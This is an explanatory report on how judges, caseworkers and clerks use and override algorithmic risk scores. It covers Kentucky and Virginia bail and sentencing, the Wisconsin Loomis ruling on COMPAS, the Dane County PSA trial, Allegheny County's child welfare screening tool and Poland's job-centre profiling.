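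This can create a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two judges each decide 100 cases in which the law recommends release. The first sees 5 Black and 95 white defendants and raises the rate of lenient decisions by 18 percentage points for both groups. The second sees 35 Black and 65 white defendants and raises it by 6 points for both. Across the two courts, the rate rises by about 13 points for white defendants and 7.5 for Black defendants.

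Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect less political protection from the recommendation. She tested alternative explanations, including the judge's experience, contested elections, past rearrest rates and local crime. The link with the share of Black defendants stayed about as large, but was no longer statistically significant when she accounted for whether the county was rural. With 94 judges in that analysis, it is hard to separate the effect of a county's racial make-up from the other differences between Louisville and a small town.

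Black defendants had an average risk score of 6.4 points, compared with 5.3 for white defendants, mainly because more of them had missed court dates or had earlier felony and violent convictions. Because of this difference, even if every judge had followed the recommendation and demanded money bail from everyone at high risk, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to get a lenient decision. The actual difference after the reform was 9.3 percentage points, so judges' discretion accounted for more of the gap than the score did.

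### Sentencing scores in Virginia

Kentucky was not unusual in this respect. In a policy brief covering both Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argue that the effects of risk scores depend crucially on how judges use them. Virginia's judges receive the scores at sentencing, after a defendant has been convicted. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan examined the state's sentencing data and found that judges' use of the scores was "highly variable", although reformers had praised Virginia's instrument as a national model. They also surveyed the judges and found their opinions of risk assessment sharply divided.

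Later work by Stevenson and Doleac, which Albright cites, found that, as in Kentucky, judges could be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. Judges' responses to the score also varied with the defendant's age.

### What it costs when judges ignore a recommendation

In the university cases, following a score too closely harmed the people it flagged. Kentucky's recommendation could only help defendants, so when a judge overrode it, the defendant had to find money or stay in jail. Those overrides may have protected people, but a study of judges elsewhere suggests that many such overrides don't.

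In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues compare judges who follow recommendations to release with judges who don't. About 15% of the judges followed these recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the advice often did so because they gave more weight than the instrument did to criminal history or the seriousness of the charge. Judges' area, age and former occupation helped predict how closely they followed the advice, but the factors the researchers observed left half of the variation unexplained.

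The judges who followed the recommendations most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, but the recidivism rate, the share of defendants who reoffended, was no different. For example, if one judge releases 20 of 100 defendants and another releases 65 of 100, and 15 of each judge's 100 defendants later reoffend, the first judge has jailed 45 more people with no visible gain in safety.

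This comparison rightly counts everyone assigned to the judge, including those who stayed in jail. Looking only at released defendants would favour a judge who released almost nobody. The result is still surprising, since people can't commit crimes in the community from jail. Either the extra people whom lenient judges released rarely offended, or detention prevented some crimes but led to others later, for instance because people lost their jobs. Both explanations have the same implication for overall safety.

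Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the least compliant judges followed the advice more often, more people could go free with no effect on public safety. This holds only if the more and less compliant judges had comparable defendants, or if the researchers fully adjusted for the differences. If the strict judges worked in areas where defendants were more dangerous, equal recidivism might mean that their strictness was working, and releasing more people would raise crime. This concern is reasonable because a judge's area helped predict compliance. The conclusion also assumes that strict judges, if they became more lenient, would release the same kinds of people as the lenient judges do now.

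The study measured recidivism, but bail is also meant to bring people back to court. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) examines a different Kentucky programme, which automatically released some people arrested for low-level offences without bail. The programme reduced the total hours that arrested people spent in detention by 43%, but missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Most people would probably accept these results for minor offences, but someone who cares a great deal about missed court dates could reasonably object.

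The racial results from the RAND study and from Kentucky are more consistent than they first appear, because both suggest that the disparities came largely from uneven use of the recommendations. In the RAND study, racial disparities in detention fell as judges followed the recommendations more closely. In Kentucky, the recommendation widened the racial gap because judges in places with more Black defendants followed it less. However, a score that puts more Black defendants above the cutoff will produce some disparity even when every judge follows it.

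Judges may sometimes be right to depart from a score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm. Adding details about each case, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's own recommendation, made these judges' decisions easier to predict and those of the less successful judges harder to predict. The better judges may therefore have been using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. The sample is small, and the added details included the defendant's race, so the finding is suggestive at best. Still, it gives courts a reason to check which judges' overrides turn out well before discouraging all overrides.

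On 14 April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Kentucky's Supreme Court expanded the automatic release programme to cover more people awaiting trial. For the people it covered, the programme removed the step at which judges had often set the recommendation aside. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy (2020) argued from court data that the additional releases had not made the public less safe, and wanted the orders made permanent. Crime, policing and court schedules all changed during the pandemic, so those months are weak evidence about ordinary times.

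## Warnings and a randomised trial in Wisconsin courts

Kentucky changed bail decisions by attaching advice to a risk level that judges already had. Wisconsin tried a different safeguard in 2016, when its highest court ordered that a written warning accompany COMPAS, a risk score that judges were seeing at sentencing. A better test of whether scores help began in 2017, when Dane County, which includes the state capital, Madison, started giving judges a different score in a random half of bail hearings and withholding it in the other half.

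### A score in a sentencing report

The order comes from the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a case about sentencing, not bail. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS, made by Northpointe, uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for pretrial risk, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone.

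The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the high scores were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision) and the risk assessment. The two sentences totalled six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

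### Three objections

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

His first objection was that he could not check the score's accuracy, because Northpointe treats the weights in its formula as a trade secret. The court answered that he could check the facts used to calculate it. The assessment listed 21 questions and answers, such as how many times he had been arrested (12). A defendant can therefore correct a wrong number of arrests but cannot show that the formula gives arrests too much weight. Someone refused credit in the US is in much the same position.

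Loomis also argued that the score described a group, while the law entitled him to a sentence based on his own case. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the sentence, but thought the score was useful as one piece of information among several. As an example of how the score can mislead, the court cited Wisconsin's corrections department, which said that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and failures under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence.

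The last objection was that COMPAS takes gender into account. The court approved this, reasoning that men and women reoffend at different rates, so an instrument that ignored gender would misjudge both. But the court never found out how COMPAS used gender, so it didn't know which group was put at a disadvantage. Loomis contended that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, which would raise a man's score. The state contended that COMPAS ranked each person against others of the same gender, which would tend to lower a man's score, because a record that stands out among female offenders may be ordinary among male ones.

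### What the court allowed and forbade

The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may use it as one relevant factor, but not the deciding one, in judging whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They may also use it as a factor in setting the conditions of supervision and in diverting low-risk offenders from prison.

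These rules are hard to apply together. Suppose two offenders would both normally go to prison, but the judge diverts the one who scores 2 and imprisons the one who scores 9. The diversion is a permitted use of a low score. But if the cases were otherwise alike, the score determined who went to prison, which the court forbids.

Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the limit in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017), filed when Loomis took his case to the US Supreme Court, similarly distinguished considering a score from basing a sentence on it. A judge can easily say they only considered a score when they in fact relied on it.

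The court also requires judges to explain which other factors "independently support" the sentence. This safeguard is weaker when those factors overlap with the score. COMPAS is based largely on criminal history, and its questions about Loomis covered his arrests, his returns to custody on parole and new charges on probation. By citing both Loomis's history and his score, the judge partly counted the same facts twice, as a misconduct panel does when it lists an AI-writing score and formulaic prose separately.

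In Loomis's case, the court concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight", based on his statement at a later hearing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it. This may well be true, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had not mentioned COMPAS. But the judge was defending his own decision, and nobody can check what he would have done without the score.

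### The five cautions

Any sentencing report that includes a COMPAS assessment must now list the limits on its use. It should also tell the judge that:

- Northpointe's claim of trade secrecy has prevented disclosure of how COMPAS weighs factors and determines scores
- the scores use group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
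- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, no study has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change
- its makers developed it for corrections staff deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

The court wanted these cautions updated as evidence came in. If someone validated COMPAS in Wisconsin, for example, the fourth should change.

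### Whether a warning can work

The opinion cites no study in which a warning changed judges' sentences. It cites an argument by the law professor Cecelia Klingele that officials who don't know a tool's limits are likely to misuse it. That is plausible, but officials who do know the limits may still misuse the tool. Loomis's judge already had the most important warning, that the score was not meant to decide on prison, but he cited the score when he ruled out probation. This is only one case, and the judge may have given the score little weight because of the warning.

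There is also reason to expect little from these particular cautions, because a judge can't tell from them how far to adjust. Suppose that 60% of offenders with a certain score reoffend nationally. The rate in Wisconsin might be 45% or 70%, and a judge who learns only that nobody has checked has no reason to move the estimate in either direction. The caution about race is even harder to use. A judge can't mark down the scores of Black defendants, because defendants have a right not to be sentenced on the basis of race. The judge can only give everyone's score less weight or carry on as before.

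Judges would also struggle to evaluate the research. The opinion describes a 2007 review for California's prison system that could not recommend COMPAS for use on individuals. A 2010 study for the same system called COMPAS reliable. The tool's general reoffending scale had reached 0.70, the conventional standard, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance, but its violence scale fell short. Justice Abrahamson wanted trial judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. But she wrote that the Supreme Court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem", and that it had refused a brief from Northpointe although it "needed all the help it could get". A trial judge is unlikely to understand the tool from five short cautions if the Supreme Court could not understand it in the three months between argument and judgment.

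A warning can help a defence lawyer, who can quote it when a prosecutor presents a high score as a reason for prison. But on appeal it can work against the defendant. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin treated the warning in Loomis's report as evidence that the judge had known the score's limits, which made the sentence easier to uphold. Like Turnitin's advice not to act on its score alone, the warning depends on someone else to follow it. Northpointe's successor, equivant, could present the ruling as an endorsement. Its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* is subtitled "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", although it also quotes the condition that courts use the score properly.

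A court system could test the warning by attaching it to a random half of sentencing reports and comparing the sentences. Dane County ran a similar experiment, but it tested how a risk score affected bail decisions.

### The Public Safety Assessment

The county tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose development was funded by the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures. Kentucky had adopted the same instrument in 2013. The PSA uses nine factors to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also produces a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent offence. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, in *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), list what goes into each:

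| Factor | Missed court | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young age at arrest | | Yes | Only if the current charge is violent |
| Violent current charge | | | Yes |
| Another charge pending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier felony conviction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier violent conviction | | Yes | Yes |
| Missed court date in the past two years | Yes | Yes | |
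| Older missed court date | Yes | | |
| Earlier sentence of incarceration | | Yes | |

For missed court and the violence flag, the two conviction rows count as one factor, any earlier conviction. Staff can calculate everything from records without interviewing the defendant. Unlike COMPAS, the PSA doesn't use gender. By the reasoning in *Loomis*, this should make it less accurate for both men and women.

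A separate table, the Decision Making Framework, combines the scores with local policies, state law and available resources to produce a recommendation. In Dane County, the recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court. The PSA's guidelines have since replaced the framework with a "release conditions matrix", and detention is no longer one of the recommendations.

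### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial's design and first results. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case. They gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history if the last digit of the case number was even, and none of this if it was odd. Clerks assigned the numbers in sequence as cases arrived, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and could hear from the lawyers.

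The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The interim analysis covers 1,891 people from the trial's first 12 months, counting only each person's first case. Imai and colleagues found that providing the PSA had "little overall impact" on decisions. In each group, 705 people received a signature bond.

That average hides changes in both directions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge never saw. Their counts give these rates:

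| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The first two changes nearly cancelled out, so the total barely changed. The judge agreed with the PSA in 69.9% of cases without seeing it, so most of the agreement in the other group probably had nothing to do with the printout. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of hardening. Where the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge still decided against it almost half the time.

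In the final results, published in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) similarly found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest, 58% were given a signature bond without the PSA and 45% with it. Nearly all of the difference was due to greater use of cash bail of $500 or less, which was set for 19% without the PSA and 30% with it.

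These changes had no detectable effect on outcomes. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases in the PSA group and 27% in the other group. The researchers also found no significant change in violence, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial disparities. They concluded that the PSA had brought neither the hoped-for improvements nor any harm. Someone who scored 5 and had to find $500 might still consider that a harm, since the extra bail produced no visible gain in safety.

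### Why better-matched decisions changed nothing

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not distinguish high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. People who scored high for risk of missing court missed it only modestly more often than people who scored low. But that comparison leaves out anyone who spent the whole period in jail. If judges kept the riskiest high scorers there, the scores would look less accurate than they were.

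The other explanation is that cash bail hardly affects behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. The rest would do the same either way. Suppose in 1,000 hearings the PSA moves 40 people from a signature bond to cash bail and 40 the other way, and the 5% are spread evenly among them. The changes would then prevent two incidents and allow two others. Even if all 80 moved to cash bail, that would prevent only four incidents, too few for a trial of this size to detect. If this explanation is right, it is a reason to doubt cash bail, however accurate the score is.

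### Counting errors nobody can see

The trial also tested whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure because, as in Kentucky, a new arrest can reveal that a release was a mistake, but no one can observe whether a person required to pay bail would have avoided arrest without that requirement. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Random assignment solves part of it. Let *q* be the share of all arrested people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The share wrongly given cash bail is *q* minus the share correctly released. Nobody knows *q*, but chance decided who was in which group, so it should be the same in both and drops out of the comparison:

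change in total errors = change in wrongful releases − change in correct releases

In Imai and colleagues' interim figures for new arrests, wrongful releases fell from 22.4% of cases without the PSA to 21.3% with it, and correct releases rose from 52.4% to 53.1%. Total errors therefore fell by a little under two percentage points. For missed court dates, total errors calculated the same way rose by just under one point.

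Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement using slightly updated data and a fuller version of this method. But a rough calculation puts the margin of error for new arrests at about seven points either way, so the interim data could not rule out a useful gain or a real loss. The version they published in PNAS in September 2025 still uses the interim data.

They also asked how the PSA would have done without a judge. The trial had no such group, so they could only calculate a range for the result. They found that following the recommendations automatically would have been less accurate than the judge's own decisions, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

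This finding partly reflects the county's threshold for recommending cash bail. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. Counting errors gives an unnecessary bail the same weight as a wrongful release. With equal weights, the expected-cost rule from the first section justifies cash bail only for people who are more likely than not to misbehave, and few arrested people are that risky. A county that considers a new crime much worse than an unnecessary bail could defend a stricter table. Imai and colleagues similarly conclude that the recommendations are too severe unless a new crime is considered bad enough.

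### What one county can show

The trial measured how a few officials in one county reacted to one instrument. The final summary calls them "Commissioners", judicial officers who handle first hearings, while the interim papers mostly refer to "the judge". An article carried by The Good Men Project says a single judge held all the hearings. Either way, there were too few to represent American judges, who differ widely in how closely they follow such advice, as the RAND study found. Random assignment makes the comparison within Dane County fair, but the results may not apply to other counties.

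The officials saw the PSA in half of their cases. If they learned from it which facts matter and applied that knowledge to the other half, the trial would understate the effect of introducing the PSA. Imai and colleagues found no sign of this in the interim data. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the printout, so some of the effect may have come from their arguments.

The results are consistent with Kentucky's. Kentucky law recommended release for many people whom judges had been refusing to release, whereas Dane County's table recommended stricter decisions than the judge made. Judges may follow advice to be lenient more readily than advice to be strict, or they may give more weight to a statute than to a printed recommendation. The two studies can't distinguish between these explanations.

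A hearing described by PBS Wisconsin shows how a small shift can happen. A man with three pending misdemeanour cases had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. Asmus, the official deciding the case, said "I think it's a close call" and ordered a signature bond to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The score was decisive only because he had found the other arguments evenly balanced.

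Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, told local officials that all eligible defendants in custody would have a PSA from 3 January 2020. The county made this change without waiting for the final results, which came four years later.

### How judges describe their use of scores

DeMichele and colleagues' interviews with judges in three places that had adopted the PSA early suggest why judges follow scores only some of the time. Their paper's title refers to a theory that judges decide mainly by intuition and need something to make them stop and think. A score that conflicts with a judge's hunch could do this. The study does not test the theory, and some of what the judges said counts against it. Those who liked the PSA best recommended it to less experienced colleagues but tended to treat it as confirming what they had already decided.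 Loomis's judge similarly said that COMPAS "reinforced" his view.

One judge guessed that judges are right 50% of the time, the PSA 60%, and the two together 80%. The Dane County trial showed no such benefit from combining them. Other judges wanted the instrument validated on local data, and the lack of such validation is also among the cautions in *Loomis*.

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts. Many doubted the scores' accuracy but used them when the scores suited their purposes. Judge Brown found them most useful when he had no time to read the file. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tiny amount of crack, because it reflected an old record. In a hearing that Esthappan watched, she cut short a lawyer's argument and detained a man with a low score because he had carried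 a high-capacity gun magazine.

The judges also worried about blame. Those in one county spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, about not wanting to appear in it tomorrow for a decision made today. Judge Hall admitted he sometimes cited the score to justify releasing a defendant whom a victim wanted locked up. These accounts directly support the blame theory from the Kentucky research, which had been inferred only from patterns in judges' decisions.

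Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The interviews are better evidence that judges cite scores selectively than that they do so to be punitive, because Judge Hall used the score to be lenient. Like the Kentucky research, though, the interviews suggest that being harsher than a score indicates does not hurt judges politically.

These are judges' own accounts, and people don't always know why they decided as they did. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. But in Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the recommendations in about 70% of the cases where the judge hadn't seen them. A judge could therefore truthfully give that survey answer without having been influenced by the score.

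### Pretrial scores in 2025 and 2026

Risk scores spread quickly in American bail hearings. Esthappan reports that only 12 jurisdictions used them at the turn of the century. By a 2022 count, 11 states used them statewide, along with 228 counties elsewhere. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that more than 40 jurisdictions have adopted the PSA. These figures may have changed, because local politics affects whether states adopt or drop such tools.

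Support among reformers has weakened. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy organisation that had promoted risk assessment as an alternative to money bail, withdrew its support. It argued that the tools reproduce racial inequality because they are built on data from an unequal justice system. One judge in the study by DeMichele and colleagues also objected that men of colour have more arrests and convictions for the instrument to count because they are heavily policed. The objection is serious, but without the score, judges still have the same criminal records and no common way of weighing them. A court that drops its score has to check whether disparities fall as a result.

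Courts have continued to use the PSA despite such criticism. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (January 2024) noted that other parts of Wisconsin used it too. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) presents a validation of the PSA in a South Dakota county, including separate analyses by race and gender. Wisconsin had no such local validation for COMPAS in 2016. A validation can show whether a score ranks defendants correctly, but testing whether judges make better decisions with it requires a trial like Dane County's.

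Dane County is starting again with a broader plan. According to WisPolitics' *Dane County Selected for Strategic Pretrial Planning Project*, the county will examine decisions from a person's first contact with the police to the end of the case, and explore research partnerships with a laboratory at the University of Notre Dame. If bail changes the behaviour of only one arrested person in 20, the county may gain more from testing other ways of getting people to court than from a more accurate score.

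## Human review of scores in child welfare, job centres and pretrial services

Institutions that use scores usually promise that a person makes the final decision. This protects people only if the reviewer notices wrong scores and feels free to override them. The Dane County trial couldn't test that directly, because nobody knew which scores were wrong. A software fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made such a test possible.

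### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone phones Allegheny County's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to visit the family and investigate. The worker hears the allegation and can look up hundreds of items in public records, including the family's earlier welfare cases and criminal history. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses such records into a score from 1 to 20. The county meant it mainly for calls where the risk was unclear.

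*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool calculates its score. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The tool converts each probability into a rank from 1 to 20, with 5% of cases at each rank. It then shows the worker the highest rank that either model gives any child in the report.

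If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". This makes investigation the default, but a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves. About 15% of children score 18 to 20, but larger families get the label more often because one high-scoring child is enough. If three siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one scored that high would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. Siblings share parents and records, so the real increase is smaller.

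Even a correctly calculated score is often wrong about a particular child. The model had an accuracy of 0.72, according to a 2019 county report cited in *Better Together?* (2025). This means it would rank a child whom the authorities later removed from home above a child they did not remove about 72% of the time.

### Decisions made with miscalculated scores

After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros where the records held other values, so call workers had seen some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with those the tool should have shown. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation.

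Workers took the tool into account but did not always follow it. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but chose different kinds of reports afterwards. Among reports that would have received the mandatory label if the score had been calculated correctly, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

| Reports after the launch | Share investigated |
|---|---|
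| All | about 45% |
| Labelled mandatory, correctly or not | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

Workers were very good at spotting scores that were too low. They investigated reports that should have been labelled mandatory at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

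Workers did less to offset scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the families that the tool had labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of those families had correct scores just below 18, and workers might have investigated them anyway. The 66% rate for all reports labelled mandatory includes the mistaken labels, so comparing it with 57% slightly understates how well workers told the two groups apart. If a quarter of the labels were mistaken, workers investigated 69% of the correctly labelled reports. Outside the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable sign that workers noticed overestimates. The blame theory from the Kentucky research would predict this imbalance, since a missed case of abuse can become a scandal and an unnecessary visit rarely does. However, the data don't show workers' motives.

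The results of the investigations suggest that the workers' suspicions were sound. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score had been too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest. Across all investigations, the share that led to no services fell from 63% before the launch to 56% after it. However, offering services is another official's judgment and doesn't directly measure whether a child was in danger.

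A "wrong" score in this study is one calculated from incorrect data. Workers could see the correct data in the county's records, so they could notice when a family with a long history of welfare cases had a surprisingly low score. The records would not have helped them in the same way if the data were right but the model gave too much weight to a factor such as a parent's past use of public services. The study is therefore better evidence that reviewers catch errors in the data than in the model itself.

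De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers' access to the records helped, as did their experience of making these decisions before the tool existed. They also wonder whether the lack of explanations for the tool's scores helped. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the original records. The researchers could not vary any of these conditions, and their data end in December 2017. Workers hired since the launch have never done the job without a score, and may be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

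### Race and the workers' corrections

After the launch, workers investigated a slightly smaller share of reports about Black children and a slightly larger share of those about white children. Among reports that should have received the mandatory label, the investigation rate did not vary with the poverty of the family's neighbourhood. But according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues later found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them.

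These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Suppose the investigation rate was 10 percentage points higher for Black children's families than for white children's before the launch and 8 points higher after it, but would have been 15 points higher if workers had followed the tool automatically. The gap narrowed after the launch, but it would have widened without the workers' judgment. A county that saw only the narrower gap might credit the tool and decide that it no longer needed the workers.

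*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* also describes research in which call workers received little information about how the tool worked, thought it was unreliable and made a collaborative "game" of figuring it out. Workers who know a case well can apparently correct its score without understanding the model.

### Poland's profiles for unemployed people

Polish job centres also let staff change a computed result, but staff hardly ever did. From May 2014, software sorted each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the job centre could offer. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives these shares:

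| Profile | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I: likely to find work quickly | 2–5% | Mainly job referrals, with some training vouchers and business grants |
| II: in need of support | about two-thirds | A wide range of programmes |
| III: far from the job market | about 30% | Very little in practice |

Flaszyńska's *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020) puts the average share in profile II higher, at 80%. The profile made a large difference to the help people received. In her figures, referrals to work placements made up 9.9% of the help given to people in profile II and 0.8% in profile III.

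The software used 24 pieces of information, including age, gender, disability and time out of work. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), each answer scored from 0 to 8 points, and the total determined the person's profile. Some answers came from an interview in which the clerk had to match what the person said to a fixed list. The question about the main obstacle to finding work, for example, had 22 possible answers.

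The government originally intended the profile as advice, and the software asked the clerk to accept or refuse it. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results. It says they lacked the time to consider each case and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. AlgorithmWatch credits the figure only to "some early statistics", so it is less reliable than the Allegheny data. The labour ministry did collect information on overrides, including a 2014 report on why clerks had changed profiles.

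Polish job centres evidently doubted that the profiles were right, even though clerks rarely overrode them. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 offices, 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. If the software had put only 10% of people in the wrong profile, clerks who overrode 1% of results could have corrected at most a tenth of its mistakes.

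The 1% includes only open overrides, though. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks critical of the software were reluctant to overrule it but had hidden ways of working around it. Clerks could influence a profile by choosing among the listed answers, without having to refuse the result. Unemployed people learned to influence it too. According to Flaszyńska, after the questionnaire began to circulate online, some gave the answers that led to profile III so that the job centre would leave them alone. Many of them had registered mainly to get health insurance.

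Flaszyńska places much of the responsibility on staff and their training. She points out that clerks who complained that a profile ruled out some kind of help had assigned that profile themselves and could have changed it. This is formally correct but rather harsh on people who had little time and expected to be blamed for changing a profile. Her stronger criticism is that the law tied each kind of help to particular profiles, so a small scoring error could exclude someone from most of the help available.

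Job centres also differed in how they used the software. AlgorithmWatch found that the computer's decision was final in many areas, while in others the profile was only part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the scheme, concludes that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affect how well staff can oversee such software. Most earlier research had attributed over-reliance on software to the mental limits of individual reviewers.

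### How the Polish scheme ended

Courts and auditors did more than clerks to end the profiling in Poland. Unemployed people had no right to contest a profile or demand human intervention, and Fundacja Panoptykon (2016), a digital rights group, called for a right of appeal. In June 2018 the country's constitutional court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the software could use. This formal objection would have applied however carefully clerks reviewed the results.

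The national audit office then found that unemployed people at most of the job centres it inspected had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could lead to the wrong profile. It also found that the scheme could discriminate. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III, which offered the least help. Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019, and it ended on 15 June.

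Job centres can now offer any help to anyone. The questionnaire remains as an optional aid and uses the same formula to estimate how far someone is from the job market. When Flaszyńska surveyed job centres in January 2020, all 317 that replied said they could still identify the people furthest from the job market. One had replaced the old profiles with its own letters, from A to D. A wrong letter does less harm than a wrong profile did, because it doesn't legally limit the help a person can get.

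### Overrides before the judge sees the score

In American bail cases, someone may already have reviewed a recommendation before it reaches the judge. Pretrial officers collect the information, calculate the score and write the report for the court. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in this work, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions.

Virginia's officers can openly override a recommendation by entering their own and explaining it in a short paragraph. Under state guidelines, they should do this in no more than 15% of cases. Some get around the limit by leaving the recommendation in place and describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances that might persuade the judge to depart from it.

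Officers can also change what goes into the score. One counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, including informal work. A colleague at the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs, so a defendant who worked 25 hours could get a different score depending on the officer. Another officer said that when a defendant was close to the line between recommendations, he would "play with it and change it" to see whether different answers on employment and drug history changed the result, and he sometimes let the more favourable result stand.

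Suppose an officer disagrees with 250 of 1,000 recommendations. She formally overrides 150, writes discouraging notes in 60 cases, and in the other 40 changes the answers entered into the instrument so that it recommends what she wants. Her official override rate is 15%, and she appears to have agreed with the instrument in the last 40 cases. A judge who follows those 40 recommendations is following the officer's judgment, but a researcher who counts how often judges follow the score would not know this.

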